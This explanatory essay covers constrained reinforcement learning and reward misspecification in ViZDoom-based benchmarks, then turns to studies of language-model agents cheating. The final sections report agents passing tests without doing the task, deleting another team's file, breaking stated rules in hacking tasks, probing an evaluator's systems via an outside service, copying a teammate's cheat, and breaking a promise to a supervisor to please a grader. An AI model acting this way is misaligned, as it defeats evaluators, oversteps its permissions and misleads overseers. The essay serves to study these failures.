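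### A death penalty that adjusts itself

The designer of a constrained task writes a reward r and a cost c for each step, and chooses a limit, d. The agent then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the policy's average return and J_C its average total cost per episode. If a death costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, J_C is the share of episodes that end in death. A limit of 0.2 lets the agent die in one episode out of five, and the designer does not have to decide how much progress a death is worth.

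Most learning algorithms can maximise only one number. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain the usual way around this. The agent trains on r − λc, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the penalty:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it. The number α sets how fast the penalty changes.

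Suppose that in Deadly Corridor, an agent that fights takes the vest 60% of the time, earning 2,300 points, and otherwise dies after advancing 200 units, earning 200. Before any death penalty, fighting earns 0.6 × 2,300 + 0.4 × 200 = 1,460 on average, and standing still earns 0. A death penalty of λ reduces the average for fighting to 1,460 − 0.4λ, which reaches 0 at λ = 3,650. With a smaller penalty, the agent always fights and dies in 40% of its episodes, while with a larger one it never leaves the start. If these are its only options, no fixed penalty makes a 20% death rate score higher than both 0% and 40%.

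With a limit of 20%, λ rises past 3,650 and the agent stops fighting. Then λ falls and the agent starts again. It ends up fighting about half the time, which is the most the limit allows. If practice later raises its success rate to 85%, it dies in 15% of its episodes, which is below the limit, and λ falls to zero. From then on, the cost gives it no incentive to die less often.

### Two of the tasks in detail

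Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, gave each of their six tasks three difficulty levels.

In Armament Burden, the agent collects weapons and carries them back to the starting zone. The reward is 0.1 for a pistol and 1 for a BFG9000, the largest gun. In the cost formula, the pistol weighs 0.05 and the BFG9000 weighs 6, so the larger gun earns ten times the reward but weighs 120 times as much.

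An agent that exceeds its carrying capacity incurs a cost equal to the excess weight divided by the capacity. It incurs the full amount when it picks up a weapon and a tenth of it on every other step. If the capacity were 1, an agent that took a plasma rifle, which weighs 3, would incur a cost of 2 immediately and 0.2 on each later step. After 240 later steps, its total cost would reach the default limit of 50, while the rifle gives a reward of 0.85. The extra weight also slows the agent down.

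The appendix defines the reward in terms of weapons "picked up", but the rest of the paper describes a delivery task. Anyone who rebuilt the task from that formula alone might reward agents for weapons they never deliver.

Level 2 adds obstacles and raised ground that the agent has to jump onto. Level 3 adds acid pits and decoy items that add weight but give no reward. A heavily loaded agent may be unable to jump over the pits and have to find another route.

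In Remedy Rush, the agent earns a reward of 1 for a health vial, 3 for a stimpack and 6 for a medikit. Each harmful item it picks up adds 1 to a separate harm count, which has a limit of 5. Level 1 has 30 vials and 40 harmful items, while Level 3 has 10 vials and 80 harmful items. Levels 2 and 3 also go dark from time to time, and the agent can find night-vision goggles.

The other four tasks follow the same pattern:

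| Task | Objective | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic Venture | Collect armour bonuses on platforms above lava | Health lost | 50 |
| Collateral Damage | Kill enemies with rockets | Neutral units killed | 5 |
| Precipice Plunge | Climb down a cave | Health lost in falls | 50 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Blow up barrels | Neutral creatures killed, plus 0.04 per point of health lost | 5 |

### What the agents did

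Tomilin and colleagues compared six versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), training each five times for 500 million steps. Plain PPO ignores the cost. PPOCost subtracts it from the reward at a fixed weight of 1. PPOLag uses a Lagrange multiplier, and PPOPID adjusts the multiplier with a controller that also responds to how far the cost exceeds the limit and how quickly that excess is changing. PPOSauté shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains, and P3O raises a penalty when the agent breaks the limit.

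These are the average reward and cost of three of the methods on Level 1:

| Task | Limit | PPO (reward / cost) | PPOCost (reward / cost) | PPOPID (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 9.7 / 109 | 5.5 / 3.7 | 9.0 / 49.8 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 51.6 / 173 | 30.7 / 5.4 | 45.2 / 50.5 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 50.8 / 52.4 | 28.2 / 6.8 | 38.2 / 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 43.3 / 5.0 |
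| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 243 / 476 | 238 / 0.7 | 232 / 43.9 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 29.7 / 14.3 | 27.6 / 8.5 | 26.5 / 5.3 |

Plain PPO exceeded every limit, by a factor of about ten in Remedy Rush. PPOPID met each limit or exceeded it by at most about 5%. Keeping to the limit reduced reward by 5% in Precipice Plunge and by 45% in Collateral Damage, where rockets aimed at enemies also kill neutral units. PPOLag also stayed close to the limits, but it usually earned less reward than PPOPID, and the harm it caused fluctuated as the multiplier changed. An expert human player outperformed all the methods.

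In Precipice Plunge, PPOPID took 44 points of avoidable damage because its penalty shrinks once damage is below the limit of 50. PPOCost took almost no damage and reached a slightly higher reward. A designer who wants as little harm as possible therefore has to set a lower limit or keep some penalty in the reward. The limit also applies only to the average, so an agent that killed 50 neutral units in one episode and none in the next nine would meet a limit of 5.

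On Level 2 of Armament Burden, four of the five methods that took the cost into account earned more reward than plain PPO, which ignored it. PPO averaged 4.2, PPOPID 5.5 and PPOCost 7.6. PPOSauté, the exception, averaged 1.6. Overloaded agents are slow, so a better reward-maximiser would have learned to carry less without any penalty. The penalty seems to have worked as a shaping reward, helping agents avoid a mistake that PPO did not learn to avoid from its returns.

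The researchers also mapped where agents went. In Precipice Plunge, PPO jumped straight down the cave, while PPOPID followed the winding path. In Volcanic Venture, PPO ran in circles across the lava. During training in Remedy Rush, PPOPID first learned a risky route with high reward, then hardly moved, and finally learned to collect items safely.

Constrained agents often earned much less reward on harder levels. PPOPID's reward in Remedy Rush fell from 38.2 on Level 1 to 13.5 on Level 3, where agents rarely found the goggles and moved only during the brief periods of light. When Tomilin and colleagues split 300 million training steps evenly across the three levels, the agent learned to look for the goggles on an easier level and kept doing so. It earned 18.8 on Level 3, compared with 6.7 for an agent that spent all 300 million steps there, and both stayed within the limit.

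Part of the difficulty was recognising what was on the screen. Colouring each object by type raised PPOPID's reward in Armament Burden by 21% on Level 2, while its cost stayed similar.

### Fixed penalties that are too low or too high

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOCost on Level 1 with four different weights to find out how much this setting mattered. The table gives the resulting costs.

| Task | Limit | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
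|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 92 | 19 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 50 | 23 | 6.0 | 0.03 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 41 | 33 | 25 | 8.6 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 408 | 399 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 13 | 10 | 6.4 | 0.2 |

No weight suits all six tasks. At a weight of 2, agents in Collateral Damage still killed too many neutral units, while those in Remedy Rush and Armament Burden earned a reward of 0. The cost can also change abruptly with the weight. In Precipice Plunge, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut the cost from 399 to 2.3, and none of the four weights produced a cost near the limit of 50.

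The rewards published with these costs look too high at the lower weights. For Precipice Plunge they are 610 and 442, but agents that jumped to the bottom earned about 243 in the main experiments. The researchers probably added the full cost back to the reward after subtracting only a fraction of it. Correcting for that gives 242 in both cases.

In Collateral Damage, the penalty is too low. At a weight of 1, killing one neutral unit cancels the reward for killing one enemy. Based on the main results, PPOCost's careless policy would score 68.7 − 24.0 = 44.7 under this combined reward, while PPOPID's careful policy would score 43.3 − 5.0 = 38.3. Because the careless policy scores higher, the reward is misspecified for a designer who wants no more than five neutral deaths.

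On Level 2 of Remedy Rush, PPOCost failed to learn careful collecting, even though careful collecting scores well above doing nothing under the combined reward. With the penalty weight again at 1, PPOCost earned 0.01 and picked up almost nothing, while PPOPID's policy would have scored 32.9 − 5.2 = 27.7. The penalty can look too high because plain PPO collected 61.9 points and 62.2 harmful items, for a combined score of −0.3, so an agent at that skill level does slightly better by standing still.

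An adjustable penalty helps with this second problem because, unlike a fixed one, it falls while the agent stands still. Standing still has zero cost, so λ drops until moving is worth the penalty again, and the agent gets another chance to practise. That fits the sequence in Remedy Rush, where PPOPID nearly stopped and then recovered.

Choosing penalty weights by hand becomes harder as the number of harms grows. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and rarely running out of energy. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only requirement, the agent met it at every weight, and at many weights it was still good at reaching the goal. Only two of 49 combinations produced an agent that was good at the task and met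 both the marker and lava requirements, and none of 343 did so for all three requirements.

*Position* (2025), which recommends constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, attributes problems like these to solving a substitute for the constrained problem. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to HASARD with simulated robots, supports the recommendation but also shows a trade-off between safety and reward. It tested eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 cases in total. PPOCost stayed within the limit on 88% of the tasks at the easiest level and 25% at the hardest. PPOLag stayed within it in 96% of all cases, but had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O had the highest in eight, but broke the limit in 29% of cases.

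Those agents received sensor readings. When agents received images instead, no method, not even plain PPO without a limit, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, agents earned less reward with images and found the limit harder to meet. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning safe behaviour from pixels remains largely unsolved.

### When the limit is zero

HASARD has a stricter version in which any violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty in the game. On Level 1 of this version, PPOLag avoided most harm by doing almost nothing, and its average reward was between 0.01 and 1.15 on five of the six tasks.

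The update rule helps explain this. With d = 0, λ rises whenever the agent causes any harm and can never fall, because the cost cannot go below the limit. The agent's early mistakes therefore raise the penalty permanently, even if it later stands still. Tomilin and colleagues suggest lowering the limit gradually to zero, but they did not test this.

Precipice Plunge was the exception. PPOLag learned to climb down to the bottom without a damaging fall and earned 194, while plain PPO earned 38 for its first leap before the episode ended.

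Plain PPO did surprisingly well in the strict version of Armament Burden, where an overloaded agent drops everything it is carrying. It learned to leave the heavy weapons alone and averaged 14.0, compared with 9.7 in the ordinary version. It needed no cost signal because overloading directly reduced its reward.

An impossible limit causes a similar problem. Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, and the multiplier λ grew until learning collapsed. Capping the multipliers' relative size prevented the collapse. In another experiment, an agent with five achievable requirements met them all but failed at its main task. Adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes fixed this.

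### Choosing the limit or the penalty

A limit is easier to interpret than a penalty, but someone still has to choose it. HASARD's default limits came from experiments and are meant to make the tasks challenging while leaving some room for error. Roy and colleagues recommend costs that are either 0 or 1 at each step, so the limit becomes a frequency, such as being in lava 1% of the time. This works less well when the amount of harm matters, such as when a fall could take off 2 points of health or 80.

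*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost function and the limit from preferences, for cases where the designer cannot state the harm precisely. The risk of error then lies in the preference judgements and the model that learns from them, rather than in the designer's formula.

Another approach keeps a single reward but lets the agent set the penalty. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe move. *ROSARL* (2023) tested a related rule in a grid with lava, where the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step. The designer still has to say which moves are unsafe but doesn't choose a weight or a limit. This suits harms that should be as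 rare as possible, though it gives the designer no obvious way to set a particular rate of harm.

### Faults in the cost

Like reward functions, cost functions can be misspecified and leave out some harm. In Collateral Damage, the cost counts only the neutral units that the agent kills, so wounding them adds no cost. In Volcanic Venture, the cost is the agent's previous health minus its current health. If a designer added medikits to the map, healing would count as negative cost, and an agent could walk through lava, heal itself and finish with a total cost of zero.

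In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) shows how much the list of harms matters. A robot in a five-by-five grid is meant to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts squares with no visible dirt. An agent trained on this reward hid two pieces under rugs and delivered none.

Osei then added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and 1 for still holding undelivered dirt at the end, with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost. The new agent covered no dirt, delivered two pieces, and finished with a cost of 1, so it was still carrying a third piece when time ran out. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, since this agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

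Osei proves that in this grid the sensor's total equals the number of pieces delivered plus the cost. A hard limit on the cost would therefore guarantee that the sensor's total never exceeded deliveries by more than that limit. The proof works because the two costs cover every way of raising the sensor's total without a delivery. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, it would gain sensor reward without adding to the cost, and the guarantee would fail.

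Agents that learn to predict cost can miss harm even when the designer has listed it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of 0. The safe action earns a reward of 0, and the unsafe one earns 1 but has a real cost of 1. The agent trains inside a learned model that has never encountered the harm and so predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent chooses the unsafe action, and the real cost keeps raising the penalty weight λ, but the choice doesn't change because λ is multiplied by a predicted cost of 0.

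Adding a safety margin to the estimated cost does not reliably help. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) tested fixed margins, and agents broke the limit more often with a margin of 5 than with a margin of 3.

Even a perfect cost would not fix faults in the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint while exploiting a reward that misses the designer's goal. HASARD's published formula for Precipice Plunge has such a fault, because it gives 0.05 for each unit the agent descends and subtracts nothing when the agent goes up. Under the formula as written, an agent that jumped on the spot would earn a reward on every landing, and it would take no damage because short drops cause none.

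The trained agents do not seem to have exploited this. On Level 1, PPO averaged 243.42 and TRPO 243.41, as expected if both earned the reward for a single trip to the bottom. Either they never discovered the trick or the game's code rules it out. A limit on fall damage would not have prevented the trick.

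## Does a more capable agent do better or worse under a wrong reward?

More skill can make a faulty reward harmless or expose the fault. In Deadly Corridor, an agent that usually dies in a fight earns more by running, but one that can clear the corridor earns most by surviving and taking the vest, which is what the designer wants. In CoastRunners, the boat had to time its laps to hit the targets as they reappeared. A less skilled agent might have missed them and earned more by following the course.

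Whether a more capable agent does better or worse under a wrong reward depends on which behaviour earns the highest return. A more capable agent can do everything a weaker one can, so the best return it can achieve never falls as it improves. In Deadly Corridor, the intended behaviour earns the highest return, and the reward misleads only agents that cannot manage it. Circling earns the highest return in CoastRunners, so an agent that becomes good enough to circle has a reason to abandon the race.

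### Nine wrong rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran what appears to be the first systematic test of how capability affects reward hacking. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each deliberately different from a true reward that expressed what they wanted. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. The agents had four kinds of task:

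- driving cars among simulated human drivers
- tightening or loosening social-distancing rules during an epidemic, in a population based on Austin, Texas
- deciding every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes
- flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*

The main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

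| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of fault | Did larger networks do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short journeys | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes, suddenly |
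| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalises shooting | Wrong measure | No |
| Insulin | Rewards low risk instead of low cost | Wrong measure | Yes, but not suddenly |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell sharply at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these switches phase transitions.

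The kind of fault seems to matter. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four with wrong measures. A proxy with wrong weights still counts everything the designer cares about, so a better agent may improve all of it at once. If the proxy leaves something out, the agent gains nothing by protecting it.

Deadly Corridor and CoastRunners fit this pattern. The corridor's reward counts progress, the vest and death but weights them poorly, while CoastRunners rewards hitting targets instead of progress around the course. However, nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a rule, and the lane-change proxy misled larger networks even though its only fault was a wrong weight.

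A larger network does not always make a better agent, so Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing gave the agent a less noisy estimate of how many people had the disease, and the true reward fell slightly.

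In *Riverraid*, longer training on the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward under that proxy, so the effect of a wrong reward can depend on which kind of capability improves.

### The car that stops on the ramp

One of the sudden shifts happened where cars from a ramp join a busy main road. The agent sets the acceleration of a car on the ramp, and it observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars just ahead and behind. Pan and colleagues wanted a short average journey time, but they rewarded a high average speed.

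Small networks merged the car onto the main road, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Traffic on the main road then kept its speed, and the average speed rose because far more cars were on the main road than on the ramp. The average journey became much longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

Some invented numbers show how both averages can rise. Suppose 19 cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car merges, everyone drives at 20 metres a second and arrives in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 metres a second and arrive in 40 seconds. The two averages for all 20 cars are then:

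- Speed: (19 × 25 + 0)/20 = 23.75 metres a second, up from 20
- Journey time after a wait of w seconds: (19 × 40 + w)/20, which is above 50 once w passes 240

The stopped car can lower the average speed by only a limited amount, because its speed cannot go below zero, but its journey time has no upper limit. After a ten-minute wait, the average journey is 68 seconds, even though the average speed during the first 40 seconds is higher than it would have been with merging.

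After leaving out ambiguous cases, Pan and colleagues sorted 23 policies for merging traffic by their true reward and found 16 acceptable and seven problematic. They judged even a network with one hidden layer of four units acceptable, so a designer who tested only small networks would have had no warning of the problem.

They also tested whether automated detectors could pick out the problematic policies without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy's choices with those of the small trusted network. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the merging task, two detectors that averaged the differences over a run scored 53% and 55%, and one that used the range of the differences scored 71%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five sets of policies tested.

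Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise together would not have been enough either. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations between the two even when agents exploited the proxy. Of the four tasks, only the merging task with the speed reward had a negative correlation.

### When the larger network may be right

Two of the five failures depend heavily on the choice of true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because the public may resist strict rules when few people are visibly ill, but a health official might well prefer the larger network's policy.

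In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, so they used more than that for each visit they prevented. Whether they did better or worse than smaller networks depends on whether the patient cares more about lowering the risk or the bill.

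In *Riverraid*, larger networks trained on a wrong reward did better on the true one. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks typically flew more skilfully, shot less and survived much longer. They scored well because the plane also earns points for passing checkpoints.

Some agents also earned a high reward under that proxy through a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. The effect of more skill therefore depended partly on whether an agent found the bug.

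### Written instructions and ViZDoom scores

The agents in these experiments could learn about the goal only from the reward. A designer can also tell a language model the goal in words, but those words may not match the reward.

Ouyang and colleagues gave their two Player-1 models written instructions for ten ViZDoom maps. Both models had first imitated 16.4 hours of human play from 172 games, then practised in the artificial games with frequent rewards. On ViZDoom, each model receives the instruction and a screenshot, writes brief reasoning, and chooses keys and mouse movements for the next two tics.

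The researchers ran 50 episodes on each map and scored the models by the map's own reward. The models had not trained on those rewards by reinforcement learning, so a fault in one of them could not have taught bad behaviour. It could only produce a misleading score. For three of the maps, the instructions and rewards compare as follows:

| Map | Instruction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Health Gathering Supreme | Search for medikits, avoid poison and survive as long as possible | +1 per tic alive; −100 for death |
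| Deadly Corridor | Fight through the corridor, reach the armour and stay alive | Distance gained; +1,000 for the vest; −100 for death |
| Battle 2 | Fight the monsters, fire accurately, stay alive and "maximize the total episode reward" | +1 per kill |

The match is close in Health Gathering Supreme, where medikits and poison affect the score only through survival.

In Deadly Corridor, the agent earns nothing for fighting, although fighting comes first in the instruction. ViZDoom's stated purpose for the map doesn't include fighting, so Ouyang and colleagues were asking for a means as well as the goal. A model that avoided every monster and took the armour would disobey part of the instruction and still get the full score. One that shot several monsters near the start and died there would follow the instruction to fight but score about −0.1 after scaling. One that ran 800 units and died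 would neither reach the armour nor stay alive, but would score 0.7.

The instruction in Battle 2 contains a conflict. Staying alive earns nothing except the chance to make more kills, so a model that maximises total reward should accept any risk that raises its expected number of kills.

Ouyang and colleagues published average scores for groups of maps:

| Maps | Smaller model, after imitation | Smaller model, after reinforcement learning | Larger model, after imitation | Larger model, after reinforcement learning |
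|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions of Health Gathering | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Deadly Corridor and My Way Home | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Deathmatch and two Battle maps | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The larger model's survival score of 0.90 means about 1,886 points per episode, so it stayed alive for an average of 54 to 57 seconds out of 60, depending on how many episodes ended in death. The smaller model lasted 48 to 50 seconds.

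Very different behaviour could produce the same score on the armour maps. The smaller model could have scored 0.60 by always finding the vest in My Way Home and always dying a quarter of the way along Deadly Corridor. It could also have done so by never finding the vest in My Way Home, but taking the one in Deadly Corridor in 44% of its episodes and dying 800 units in during the rest.

The larger model scored 0.26, which a model would also get if it never found either vest and always died about 835 units along the corridor. Ouyang and colleagues do not report separate results for the two maps or the numbers of deaths, kills or vests, so we cannot tell from their scores whether either model fought, reached the armour or stayed alive.

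The smaller model's combat score fell from 0.53 to 0.30 during reinforcement learning. The model may have become worse at fighting, or it may have become more careful, which would better follow the instruction to stay alive but might mean fewer kills.

The two models also don't provide a clean test of capability. The larger one has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. After reinforcement learning, it did better on survival and combat and worse on the armour maps. Someone would have to train both models on Deadly Corridor's reward and count how often they ran, fought and took the vest to find out what a wrong reward does to a stronger learner.

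### How often language-model agents cheat

Language-model agents that write code or operate computers can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often they do this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

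Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases. The test covers some behaviour that is closer to carelessness than to fooling a grader. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies also make some of the most capable models, so it is unclear from the ranking whether capability or training keeps the rates low.

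In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks with explicit rules about which systems they could attack. Every model tried to break the rules in some runs, and more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them, including alignment training.

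That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is limited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate trend. AISI also did not vary the training itself, so it inferred its explanation from the lack of a trend.

A more capable model may cheat in more damaging ways, even if it cheats no more often. AISI accidentally made one task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way around it. It eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A weaker model might have been just as likely to cheat but unable to attempt this.

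Instructions reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often with a warning than without one.

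The same model can also behave very differently depending on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat did not make the models more capable in general, but it may have shown them how to cheat and led them to think cheating was allowed.

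### Training that shifts a model towards its grader

A language model may also have beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model can cheat out of habit without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well when the grader rewards what the designer wants.

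To tell the two motives apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and the company's leaders prefer different ways of writing a loop in code. They swapped the two preferences in the second copy's documents, then compared how often each copy used a given style. The difference, which they call the grader gap, is large and positive if the model follows the grader's preference.

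They used documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They then applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a starker result for honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

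| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before the researchers gave it any documents. It was also the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. More training therefore improved its behaviour under one belief and worsened it under the other.

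The late checkpoint had presumably also become more capable, so this comparison cannot separate skill from a learned habit of pleasing the grader. Højmark and colleagues came closer to separating the two by comparing the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version of the same size that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. The average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the trained version.

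Redwood had trained another model, Kimi K2.5, in a similar way, but its gap changed much less. This matched Redwood's impression that the model had learned cheating less thoroughly. Training on faulty rewards does not always have the same effect, even when the developer intends the model to learn to exploit them.

These results come from OpenAI checkpoints that had not yet had safety training and from models that other researchers had deliberately taught to cheat, so they do not show how often released models seek reward. They do show that training can change how a model responds to a wrong reward without making the model larger. The CoastRunners agent had to find the lagoon by trial and error, but a model that already tries to work out what its grader rewards could look for that kind of fault in the reward from the start.
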